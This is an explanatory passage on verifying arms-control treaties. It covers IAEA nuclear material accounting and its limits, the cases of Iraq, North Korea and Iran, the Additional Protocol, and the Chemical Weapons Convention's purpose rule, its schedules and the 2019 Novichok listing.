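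Kuperman and colleagues doubt that Japan could know these amounts so precisely, since both the waste and the original contents of the fuel are hard to measure. Their doubt is reasonable, although the explanations are physically plausible and one plutonium isotope does decay into americium within decades. The shortfall averaged about 8 kg a year, small enough for measurement errors to hide easily in any single year. Random errors tend to cancel out over time, but a systematic error, such as a formula that always overestimates the plutonium in spent fuel, adds to the total every year. The IAEA therefore tracks the cumulative differences as well as the annual ones. Inspectors cannot tell from these figures alone whether a growing total comes from a biased instrument or from repeated small thefts.

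In 2005, workers found a leak at the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield, in north-west England. A pipe feeding one of the two accountancy vessels, the tanks where the plant first measured incoming plutonium, had failed. About 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel had leaked out, containing 19 tonnes of uranium and an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, or roughly 24 significant quantities. The liquid had collected inside the plant, so nobody had diverted it. But for about eight months neither the operator, British Nuclear Fuels Ltd (BNFL), nor the inspectors of Euratom, the European nuclear agency with its own safeguards system, noticed it was missing.

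The first sign of the leak was an unusual shipper/receiver difference that BNFL's safeguards department noticed in March 2005. The safety detectors, several of which were not working, had missed the leak, and it took another month to find. BNFL's review commended the department, but explained that the accounting system produced overall balances and was not designed to track material in real time. In 2001, staff from BNFL and Euratom had told an IAEA symposium that near real time accounting at Thorp was "fully operational". The case is good evidence that accounts can eventually uncover a large loss, but not that they do so in time to stop a bomb.

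Holdup can also make the official estimate too low. When the MOX plant at Cadarache in France closed in 2004, its operator expected to find about 8 kg of plutonium in the gloveboxes. By October 2009, workers had recovered 22 kg, and the French Atomic Energy Commission thought the total might reach 39 kg. At Iran's Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories, a 2011 inventory showed a discrepancy of 19.8 kg in natural uranium and waste from old experiments. That amount matters little, because it is about 0.2% of a significant quantity of natural uranium, though Kuperman and colleagues cite the discrepancy as a sign that diversion from Iran's plants is a real concern. The more useful question was whether Iran had described the experiments honestly.

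### Miller's criticism and the replies

Marvin Miller, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?*, that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plants that handle plutonium in bulk. External advisers to the agency had recommended a 90 to 95% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity, with false alarms below 5%. The IAEA acknowledged that it could not achieve this and adopted a looser target, the accountancy verification goal, based on what its instruments could detect. Critics objected that the agency had set its standard to match its equipment.

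Miller suggested better measurements in the main chemical process, more frequent balances, and better measurements of plutonium in waste. Progress on the first has been slow. He gave 1% as the uncertainty for reprocessing in 1990, and the IAEA's 2022 glossary gives the same figure. For waste, Los Alamos and other laboratories built improved neutron counters, but these work poorly on the dilute, dirty mixtures that waste usually contains.

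Defenders of safeguards emphasize frequent balances, which the IAEA calls near real time accountancy. The operator records each movement and estimates the stock inside the equipment without stopping the plant. If the 8-tonne plant runs for 50 weeks a year and closes its balance every week, it processes 160 kg of plutonium between balances. A 1% error is then 1.6 kg, and the detection limit falls to about 5.3 kg, below one significant quantity. But 50 tests a year at a 5% false alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5% requires a much stricter threshold for each test, which raises the weekly limit to about 7.6 kg. That is still just under one significant quantity (8 kg), which agrees with Miller's finding that weekly balances could detect the sudden loss of that amount.

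This result has two problems. First, the calculation ignores errors in measuring the plutonium inside pipes and tanks, and a weekly balance depends heavily on those measurements because the plant cannot clean out its equipment every week. Kuperman and colleagues cite a total uncertainty of 6% for one such measurement system at Rokkasho, a large Japanese reprocessing plant. If 100 kg of plutonium were in process, a 6% error would be 6 kg, far more than the 1.6 kg in the example. Second, someone who stole 160 g a week would collect 8 kg in a year without causing a noticeable change in any single week. Adding up the weekly results lowers the yearly limit to about 37 kg if the errors are random, but systematic errors do not cancel, and the limit then returns to around 263 kg.

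Process monitoring provides another kind of evidence by using instruments to follow the solution as it moves between tanks and software to compare the changes with the operator's account. An operator who drains a tank would have to explain where the liquid went, even if nobody knows its plutonium content to within 1%. Such monitoring would probably have shortened the delay at Thorp, and BNFL's review recommended a tracking system to detect leaks and misdirected material promptly.

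The IAEA also uses seals, cameras and unpredictable visits to make up for weak measurements. Some reprocessing plants have seals on their tanks of plutonium solution and cameras over the pools where spent fuel arrives. Operators of fuel fabrication plants regularly declare their activities to an electronic mailbox without knowing when inspectors will come. Inspectors then arrive at short notice on a random date and compare the declarations with what they find. But cameras and seals cannot cover every pipe, valve and pump, and the IAEA Bulletin (1990) warned that automation and remote handling could make material harder for inspectors to reach.

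At Rokkasho, planners tried to combine these methods from the start. The plant's design capacity is 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project there, acknowledged in 2006 that the system would fall far short of the goal of one significant quantity, even with an uncertainty of 0.7 to 0.8%. She recommended more measures, many of which inspectors could carry out during short-notice visits. Kuperman and colleagues objected in 2014 that the agency had not yet adopted those measures, and that it shared an on-site laboratory with the operator, which might allow tampering with samples.

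It is hard to measure how much protection the additional measures provide. Inspectors can calculate the chance that a balance will reveal a given loss, but nobody has an equally good way to calculate the chance that a camera, a surprise visit or an inconsistent tank reading will expose a thief who has planned for them. Jim Lovett, a former IAEA official, defended the safeguards in a talk, *International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective*, published in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1990). The combined system is surely better than the 263 kg figure suggests, since a thief would have to evade every measure at once, but the claim that it can reliably detect the loss of 8 kg rests on judgement.

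Surprise visits matter for another reason at enrichment plants. An operator could bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it to weapon grade and take it away, and the accounts would still balance because none of it had been recorded. Between 1981 and 1983, six governments, the IAEA and Euratom worked out a response for centrifuge plants. David Swindle, a technical adviser to that project, wrote in the same 1990 issue of the American Physical Society's journal that the participants worried more about secret production of highly enriched uranium than about theft of the ordinary product. They agreed on four to twelve unannounced visits a year to the centrifuge halls of plants up to a certain size. Operators had two hours to let inspectors in, which was enough time to cover commercial secrets but, the participants judged, too little to remove all evidence of illegal work.

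Since the 2000s the IAEA has reduced some routine checks in countries where it finds no sign of hidden nuclear activity. The reasoning is that stolen material is of little use to a state without a secret plant to turn it into bomb parts. Kuperman and colleagues reply that the state might send the material to another country, or that the agency might miss the plant. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center also urged the agency not to pursue this approach at the expense of better accounting at declared sites. Lighter checks on declared material are therefore safe only if inspectors can find undeclared plants.

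## Nuclear sites that were never declared

For the first twenty years of NPT safeguards, IAEA inspectors made almost no attempt to find undeclared plants. Throughout the 1980s, Iraq's accounts of its declared nuclear material balanced while the country spent heavily on a secret programme to build a bomb.

### Iraq, 1991

Iraq's declared nuclear work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. Inspectors came about twice a year to check reactor fuel, some of it highly enriched, and found it all there. INFCIRC/153 limits routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities, so the inspectors entered a few buildings and had no right to inspect the others.

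In some of those other buildings, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium. Their most advanced method used calutrons, machines that send a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than that of uranium-238, so the two isotopes land in separate collectors. American engineers had used calutrons in the Manhattan Project and then dropped them because they consumed so much electricity. Iraq built a production plant at Tarmiya and started a copy at Al Sharqat. Other teams worked on centrifuges and on the design of the bomb. The uranium came partly from phosphate ore at Al Qaim, and a secret plant near Mosul purified it, so it never entered the accounts.

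The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council gave the IAEA the right to inspect undeclared sites in Iraq, which went well beyond its ordinary powers. In June, inspectors followed a convoy of lorries leaving a military base near Falluja and photographed calutron parts on board while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment work in July, and the IAEA's Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement, the first such finding against any country.

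The accounts of the declared fuel were accurate, and after the war inspectors found the highly enriched uranium that Iraq had reported. But Iraqi technicians had also secretly made fuel, irradiated it in the inspected reactor and separated a few grams of plutonium, which the inspections were supposed to catch but missed. In 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash plan to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel between inspections. The war interrupted the plan. If Iraq had carried it out, the next stocktake would have revealed the missing uranium, but perhaps months after it was taken.

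### North Korea, 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992. Its initial report declared about 90 g of separated plutonium, which it said had come from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. The report would have passed if inspectors had only weighed the plutonium, but they also wanted to know whether North Korea had ever made more. They took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces inside the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon.

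One test gave the date of separation. Plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 every 14.3 years or so. Reprocessing strips out the americium, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the separation took place. If r is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the age in years is approximately:

t = 20.6 × ln(1 + r)

A ratio of 0.05 gives an age of about one year, and a ratio of 0.15 gives nearly three years. The samples from Yongbyon had different ages, which pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

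Inspectors also compared the isotopes in the plutonium with those in the waste. Plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should have the same mix, but these did not. North Korea therefore had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown to inspectors.

Inspectors could not tell from the chemistry whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. To find out, the IAEA asked to visit two sites where it suspected North Korea stored waste. North Korea called them military and refused. In February 1993 Hans Blix, then head of the agency, requested a special inspection, and the Board backed him after seeing American satellite photographs of the sites. North Korea responded in March by announcing that it would leave the NPT, but it suspended the decision in June. The next year its technicians unloaded the reactor without letting inspectors select fuel rods for measurement,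 which destroyed the best remaining record of how much plutonium the reactor had made.

The laboratory work succeeded, but inspectors did not get the access they requested. The sampling worked only because North Korea had let inspectors into its reprocessing plant. If it had separated all the plutonium at a hidden site, the declared 90 g might have raised no suspicion.

### Why the 1972 rules left the gap

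The drafters of INFCIRC/153 knew that a government might hide a plant, and paragraph 2 can be read to cover material the state never reported. The IAEA still left the search for secret plants largely to others. People who worked on safeguards have offered several explanations for this.

National intelligence services were expected to find undeclared nuclear sites with satellites and spies, but in Iraq they missed many. American planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the bombing began in January 1991, and inspectors later identified more than twenty sites. Iraq was enriching uranium by a method the United States had given up, and American analysts had not been looking for it.

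Experts also thought that a secret fuel cycle would be too hard to build and too easy to detect. This was reasonable around 1970, when most enrichment was done in gaseous diffusion plants, which were enormous and used vast amounts of power. Centrifuges need roughly a fiftieth of the electricity for the same work, and a centrifuge plant that can enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year can fit in an ordinary industrial building. The assumption became less reliable as centrifuge technology spread, but the inspection rules stayed the same.

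The governments that had to accept inspections also resisted wider access. West Germany and Japan were building civilian nuclear industries to compete with American, British and French firms, whose governments the NPT did not oblige to accept safeguards. They feared that inspections would bring commercial espionage and extra costs. The NPT's preamble reflects this concern by supporting the use of instruments at "certain strategic points" to follow the flow of material. This resistance seems the most durable of the explanations, because better intelligence or a more realistic view of centrifuges would not have given inspectors a right to enter undeclared buildings.

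### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA first tightened the rules it could change under existing agreements. Under the original version of a reporting rule called Code 3.1, a state did not have to send design information on a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. A government could therefore spend years building and equipping an enrichment plant without declaring it. In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors asked states to send the information as soon as they decided to build. Iran had not accepted this change when an exile group revealed its enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, and Iran argued that it had not yet been required to report the plant.

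The larger reform was the model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997 and the agency published as INFCIRC/540. Each state decides whether to accept it. Those that do must also declare many objects that contain no nuclear material, or only material too crude for full accounting.

| Object | What the state reports | What it may help inspectors find |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and concentration plants | Location, status and capacity | Uranium that bypasses the accounts, as at Al Qaim |
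| Every building on a nuclear site | Its use and contents, with a map | Secret work beside declared work, as at Tuwaitha |
| Factories for centrifuge parts and similar items | Location and scale of output | Machines for an undeclared plant |
| Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material | Location and type of work | Early work on enrichment or reprocessing |
| Exports of listed equipment | Quantity, destination and date | Purchases that the importing state has not explained |

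States also send a ten-year plan for their fuel cycle. Under a model protocol, they must give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year and let them use satellite links and other international communications (NTI, 2021). The visa rule matters because a government that issues a visa for each trip knows when inspectors are coming and can delay them.

The protocol bars inspectors from checking these reports "mechanistically or systematically", so they do not audit them as they audit plutonium. They may ask for complementary access, a visit to check that nothing undeclared is happening at a nuclear site or mine, or to settle an inconsistency elsewhere. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but if they are already inspecting a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice. The state may protect trade secrets, for example by covering equipment, as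 long as inspectors can still answer their question. At Tuwaitha in the 1980s, this right would have let inspectors into the buildings next to the ones they were inspecting.

On these visits inspectors can collect environmental samples. An inspector wearing clean gloves wipes a surface with a small cotton cloth and seals the cloth in two bags. Laboratories then search the dust for uranium and plutonium. The method works because enrichment plants leak slightly, and the escaped uranium gas reacts with moisture in the air and settles as tiny particles. A uranium oxide particle a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram, yet a laboratory can measure its isotopes. If a plant is declared to enrich uranium to 5%, a particle enriched to 60% needs an explanation.

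Sampling is more useful for deciding what inspectors should ask than for measuring the size of a violation, because a particle does not reveal how much material there was and may have come from somewhere else. In 2003 inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which said they came from second-hand centrifuge parts. The IAEA compared the traces with parts from Pakistan, and in 2005 concluded that the results mostly supported Iran's account. In 2023 inspectors at Iran's Fordow plant found particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared that it was enriching to 60%. Iran attributed them to brief fluctuations in the machines.

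The IAEA counted 144 states with an Additional Protocol in force on 30 June 2025. Six of them, the five nuclear-weapon states and India, have no comprehensive safeguards agreement, and according to NTI their protocols differ greatly from the model protocol. Countries without a protocol in force include Egypt, which has long refused to sign one while its neighbour Israel stays out of the NPT, and Iran, which signed one in 2003 but never ratified it.

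Accepting the protocol does not by itself show that a state's declaration is complete. In 2024, thirteen years after Morocco's protocol came into force, the IAEA first reached its broader conclusion that all the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

### Judging the state as a whole

With this extra information, the IAEA could assess a country as a whole instead of plant by plant. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes this method, called the state-level concept. Analysts consider all of a country's nuclear capabilities, work out the routes by which it could get material for a bomb, and choose checks to cover them. In 2014 the agency had tailored plans for 53 states, all of which had an Additional Protocol and a favourable broader conclusion.

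The agency presented the change partly as a way to save effort. Over the previous five years it had taken on 14% more nuclear material and 136 more facilities and other locations. Under the older criteria, similar reactors received similar inspections wherever they were, and most of the inspection work took place in countries with large nuclear industries, such as Japan and Canada, whether or not anyone suspected them.

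Russia led the objections that the new method would treat states unequally. Inspectors might visit a reactor in one country less often than an identical reactor in another because officials in Vienna had judged the two governments differently. Critics also worried that some of the information behind these judgements comes from other countries' intelligence services. Iran has long maintained that documents about its past weapons work, which Western governments passed to the agency, are forgeries.

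After several governments asked questions about the method at the IAEA's Board in 2013, the agency held six technical meetings with its members. It replied that the method creates no new rights or obligations, and that uniform procedures would apply to all states with the same type of agreement. It also listed the factors it takes into account, most of which are technical, such as the size of the fuel cycle, the quality of the national accounting system and whether certain measures are feasible. Two others, how well the state cooperates and the agency's past experience there, are more open to dispute.

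The critics are right that these two involve judgement, and a government in a quarrel with the agency will probably see them as punishment. But identical inspections would not give equal confidence in every country, because one with no enrichment engineers has far fewer ways to hide a plant than one that makes its own centrifuges. Any serious check that a declaration is complete has to take this into account. Making the agency explain its reasoning to the state concerned is a better protection against bias than inspecting every country identically.

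### Iran since June 2025

In Iran, inspectors lost sight of material they had already measured. Before Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, they visited Iranian facilities almost daily. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) gives the agency's last estimate of Iran's stock as 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. That 440.9 kg contains enough uranium-235 for about ten and a half significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the IAEA estimated the other 8 kg.

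The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for restarting inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the IAEA's Board adopted a resolution demanding more information. Inspectors did visit nearly all the undamaged facilities at least once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

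The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency's inspections stopped. They resumed in June, but only at the Bushehr nuclear power station, where inspectors returned in September and October. The Iranian news site Tabnak published a condensed Persian version of the agency's report of 13 November. According to this version, Iran did not give access to the Tehran research reactor or the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories, despite repeated notices. Neither was among the sites damaged in June 2025. Tabnak also describes a memorandum of 17 June between the American and Iranian presidents, under which a final deal could have included diluting the enriched uranium in Iran under IAEA supervision. President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

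In the November report, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency does not know the present size, composition or whereabouts of the stock, or whether Iran has stopped enriching uranium. But it has not found that Iran diverted any of the material. Grossi said in June that the widespread impression was that the highly enriched uranium was still near Isfahan.

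Satellites have only partly filled the gap. Early in 2026 the agency saw regular traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but it could not tell what the vehicles were carrying. Inspectors have also never visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025. They had planned to go on 13 June, the day the bombing began. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

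Some gaps in the IAEA's knowledge of Iran's nuclear program predate the war. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had provisionally followed under the 2015 nuclear deal, and ended inspectors' access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. The IAEA therefore does not know how many centrifuges Iran has. Even if inspectors found every kilogram of the old uranium stock, they still could not rule out a small plant elsewhere with uranium they had never seen.

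Even if inspectors found the old stock, they might doubt that all of it was there. Intact cylinders of uranium gas are fairly easy to weigh and sample, but if bombs burst some of them, the uranium may have spread through rubble, which would be much harder to measure. Suppose the rubble held 100 kg of uranium-235 and inspectors could measure it only as well as the IAEA expects for waste, to within 25%. The smallest shortfall they could reliably detect would then be about 82 kg, more than three significant quantities, and Iran could blame the strikes for any shortfall.

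In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran replies that it cannot allow normal inspections while the United States threatens to bomb the sites again. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand access without condemning the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). The agency answers that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances.

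The agency's legal position is strong, but Iran's complaint raises a real problem. Outsiders learn from inspectors' reports where a country keeps its most valuable material, and military attacks followed IAEA findings on Iran in 2025 and 2026. Governments that fear attack may conclude that declaring more would make them more vulnerable.

### What it takes to check completeness

Accounts can test whether a declaration is correct, but the cases suggest that inspectors should use other evidence to test whether it is complete. They can get that evidence by examining objects such as centrifuge factories, mines and dust, and by entering places the state has left off its list. Governments have to grant the right to enter those places. Iraq did so after losing a war, North Korea refused, and Iran withdrew the access it had given. Even with full cooperation, inspectors cannot prove that no secret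 plant exists, so the IAEA promises only "credible assurance".

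## Chemical weapons defined by purpose and by list

Nuclear inspectors look for a few materials, but chemical inspectors have no such short list. The CWC therefore defines what it regulates in two ways. Article II defines chemical weapons by purpose, and this definition determines what members may not have. Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what members must report and which plants inspectors visit.

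### The purpose rule

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals and their precursors only for permitted purposes, and only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone; and law enforcement, including riot control.

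Under the criterion, whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends on what the holder intends to use it for, and whether the chemical and the amount fit that purpose. A few grams of nitrogen mustard in a hospital pharmacy would not count, because doctors have used it against cancer and the amount fits that use. An army depot's five tonnes would be a chemical weapon, even if the army described the stock as medical. Article II also covers munitions and equipment specifically designed for poisoning people, and each part counts separately, so an empty shell designed to spread sarin is a chemical weapon.

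Earlier law had less need for such a rule, because the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, and a gas that soldiers release on a battlefield is plainly a weapon. The CWC bans possession too, so it has to distinguish a cylinder of chlorine at a waterworks from an identical cylinder in an army store. The rule also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. The U.S. *Senate Executive Report 104-33* describes the definition as deliberately broad, so that it includes known, unknown and future toxic chemicals.

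### The three schedules

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". They identify chemicals for declaration and inspection. Members must take the annex's criteria for each schedule into account but need not apply them mechanically.

Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no permitted use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A chemical may belong there because a state has developed, made, stockpiled or used it as a weapon. It may also qualify because it closely resembles a listed agent and probably has similar properties, because it is toxic enough and otherwise suitable for use as a weapon, or because it is the precursor in the last step of making a Schedule 1 agent.

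Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. Some are toxic enough to serve as weapons themselves, such as BZ, a hallucinogenic drug. Others are important precursors, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make mustard gas.

Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may produce in large quantities. Each has been used as a weapon, is toxic enough to become one, or is important for making other listed chemicals. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide are examples. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War, but it is on the list with the lightest controls because manufacturers need so much of it. UK government guidance (2016) describes the schedules as roughly reflecting both commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare, so a chemical's schedule is a poor guide to its toxicity.

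Only Schedule 1 chemicals have a cap on how much a state may hold. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state may have at most one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time, and may acquire at most one tonne in a year. It may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, and must be able to justify the amount. A state with 900 kg of sarin and no permitted use for it would break the treaty even though it was under the cap.

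Most production must take place at one small government-approved facility, with no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres. The state may also approve one other facility to make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, and further facilities to make up to 10 kg a year each for research or medicine. Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for research or medicine need not declare their production.

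For Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, the convention sets amounts above which a site must be declared or becomes open to routine inspection, but it sets no ceiling on production. The Schedule 2 figures below are from the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, and the Schedule 3 figures are from the OPCW's copy of the convention.

| Chemicals | What counts | Declare above | Inspect above |
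|---|---|---|---|
| BZ (Schedule 2) | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg a year | 10 kg a year |
| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg a year | 1 t a year |
| Schedule 2 precursors | Production, processing or consumption | 1 t a year | 10 t a year |
| Schedule 3 | Production only | 30 t a year | 200 t a year |

A state does not have to declare a factory under Schedule 3 if the factory buys and uses 1,000 tonnes of phosgene a year but makes none, although the state does report its total phosgene imports. It would have to declare the same factory for using two tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. States must also declare many plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

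### Thiodiglycol and chlorine

Thiodiglycol shows how the two definitions work together. A ban would hurt ink makers, who also use it. Under the schedule, a company that uses five tonnes a year must declare its plant, so the OPCW knows about it, but the amount is too small for routine inspection. If the same company bought 500 tonnes and sold only enough ink to account for five, the surplus would not fit the stated purpose and would be unlawful under the purpose rule. But a plant that uses 900 kg a year does not appear in the declarations, so the check depends on the national government knowing its own industry.

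Chlorine is not on any schedule. Arms Control Law's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a blog post about an attack in Syria on 7 April, explains that chlorine is a chemical weapon when someone releases it in war, in a terrorist attack or in any other deliberate attempt to harm people or animals. There is little doubt about the law here, but outsiders often learn of the holder's intention only when the gas has been released.

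*The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think* (Costanzi, 2023) cites a count by the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, of chemical attacks in Syria. The institute found 38 attacks that killed 1,444 people before Syria joined the CWC in October 2013, and 311 attacks that killed 517 people afterwards. It attributed almost all of them to the Syrian government, which denied any breach with the support of a minority of CWC members. Most of the later attacks used chlorine, which Syria could still obtain lawfully because it is needed for water treatment.

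Costanzi argues that the fall in deaths shows the value of destroying Syria's declared stocks, which included more than 1,300 tonnes of agents and precursors. The earlier figure is dominated by the sarin attack on Ghouta in August 2013, which killed at least 1,200 people and, by some counts, more than 1,400. Without Ghouta, the average before Syria joined was therefore between about one and just under seven deaths per attack, compared with fewer than two afterwards. His argument rests mainly on the absence of a second attack on Ghouta's scale, which changes in the fighting may also help explain. Destroying the declared stocks removed deadlier weapons, but the army was still free to buy a weaker one.

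Adding chlorine to Schedule 3 would probably not have changed this, although chlorine seems to meet the criteria, since armies have used it and industry makes it in vast quantities. Plants declare production only above 30 tonnes, and an attacker needs just a few cylinders. Inspectors would have learned where Syria made chlorine but not which cylinders the army had taken. Article II's rule on munitions is more useful, because a bomb built to carry a chlorine cylinder is unlawful before anyone drops it.

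### Novichok and the 2019 amendment

In March 2018, attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. They used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that summer after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement.

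Novichoks were not on any schedule at the time, but the purpose rule already made it illegal to use them as weapons or to stockpile them for that use. Article II also treats certain plants as chemical weapons production facilities if they make an unlisted chemical that is suitable for weapons and has no permitted use above one tonne a year. A plant able to make a tonne or more of Novichok a year would therefore have been declarable. The gap in the schedules meant that smaller amounts, such as those in a research laboratory, did not have to be routinely reported.

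Adding a chemical to the schedules is easier than amending the main text of the convention. An amendment requires a special conference at which no member votes against it, then ratification by every state that voted for it. To change a schedule, a member sends a proposal to the OPCW's director-general, who has 60 days to assess the consequences. The Executive Council, which oversees the OPCW between annual conferences, has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council favours the change and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. If anyone objects, the members decide at their next annual conference. The change normally takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces the approval, so an undisputed proposal takes about a year.

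On 25 October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks to the treaty's list of chemicals (Costanzi and Koblentz 2020, *Updating the CWC*). The Council recommended this on 14 January 2019, but Russia objected in April. Russia had made its own proposal in November 2018, covering smaller parts of the two families, one further Novichok, two families of nerve agents called carbamates, and a fifth group of chemicals. The United States had studied the carbamates during the Cold War but never turned them into weapons.

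The Council did not recommend Russia's proposal, because members disagreed over whether the fifth group met the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia dropped that group in September, after the OPCW's staff concluded that it did not meet them. Members then approved both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) records that the director-general notified members on 10 December and that the changes would take effect on 7 June 2020.

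Adding the agents to the annex took more than 19 months from the first proposal and 27 from the attempted murder in which they were used. If Russia had not objected, the original proposal would have taken effect around October 2019, about eight months earlier. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, the director-general, Fernando Arias, called it the first update in the annex's history. This process is too slow to keep up with a determined chemist, but the delay made little legal difference because the ban already applied to the agents.

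After the change, states had to follow the existing Schedule 1 rules and declare facilities making the newly listed agents, as the OPCW (2020) confirmed in guidance to members. They did not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish its research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say Novichoks originated. Costanzi and Koblentz pointed out that Russia would not have to declare the site under the new rules if it finished the demolition before June 2020.

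### Why the treaty uses both, and what critics say

If a treaty banned only listed chemicals, governments would have an incentive to develop unlisted ones, and a state can have such agents for decades before they are listed, as happened with Novichoks. A purpose rule covers every agent, but on its own it would leave inspectors without a place to start, since they cannot visit every site that holds something poisonous. When a treaty uses both, a gap in the schedules makes a weapon harder to detect but does not make it legal. Using both also limits the burden on industry, because most holders of toxic chemicals never have to file a declaration.

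One objection is that many entries on the lists cover families of chemicals that share a basic structure, so that a chemist cannot avoid the rules by changing a small part of a molecule. (Lists of restricted AI chips face a similar problem when a manufacturer can sell a slightly different model.) The three schedules have only 47 entries. But according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, states declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals between 1997 and 2023. Six of the 14 entries in Schedule 2 are families, according to NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, which refers companies to separate explanations of what those families cover.

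An entry in the schedules can be too broad or too narrow. One entry in Schedule 2 covers nearly every chemical in which a phosphorus atom is bonded to a single methyl, ethyl or propyl group and to no other carbon. This includes textile flame retardants that do not appear to be useful for making nerve agents, and inspectors spend time at the plants that handle them. The United States has proposed lighter checks for this family. Schedule 1 lists the extra Novichok from Russia's proposal as a single compound, so its close relatives remain outside the schedule. In August 2020, two months after the amendment took effect, attackers poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with what appears to have been one of the unlisted Novichoks.

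Costanzi recommends replacing some single entries with families of chemicals and trimming families that are too large. This makes chemical sense, but each change needs the same procedure that Russia delayed in 2019, and industry has more reason to resist when a family includes products it sells. Adding the Novichoks was easier in that respect. *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*, from Australia's safeguards office (ASNO), reports that no Australian company had ever been interested in making or using the added chemicals.

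Critics also worry that a public list can teach people what to make. Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations, partly to protect their intelligence sources and partly for fear of advertising a new class of nerve agents. This argument was reasonable while the structures were secret, but it became much weaker in 2009, when Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published the structures in a book. Governments still made no move to list the agents until after the Salisbury attack in 2018. A family entry also gives only the structure of the agents, not the way to produce them.

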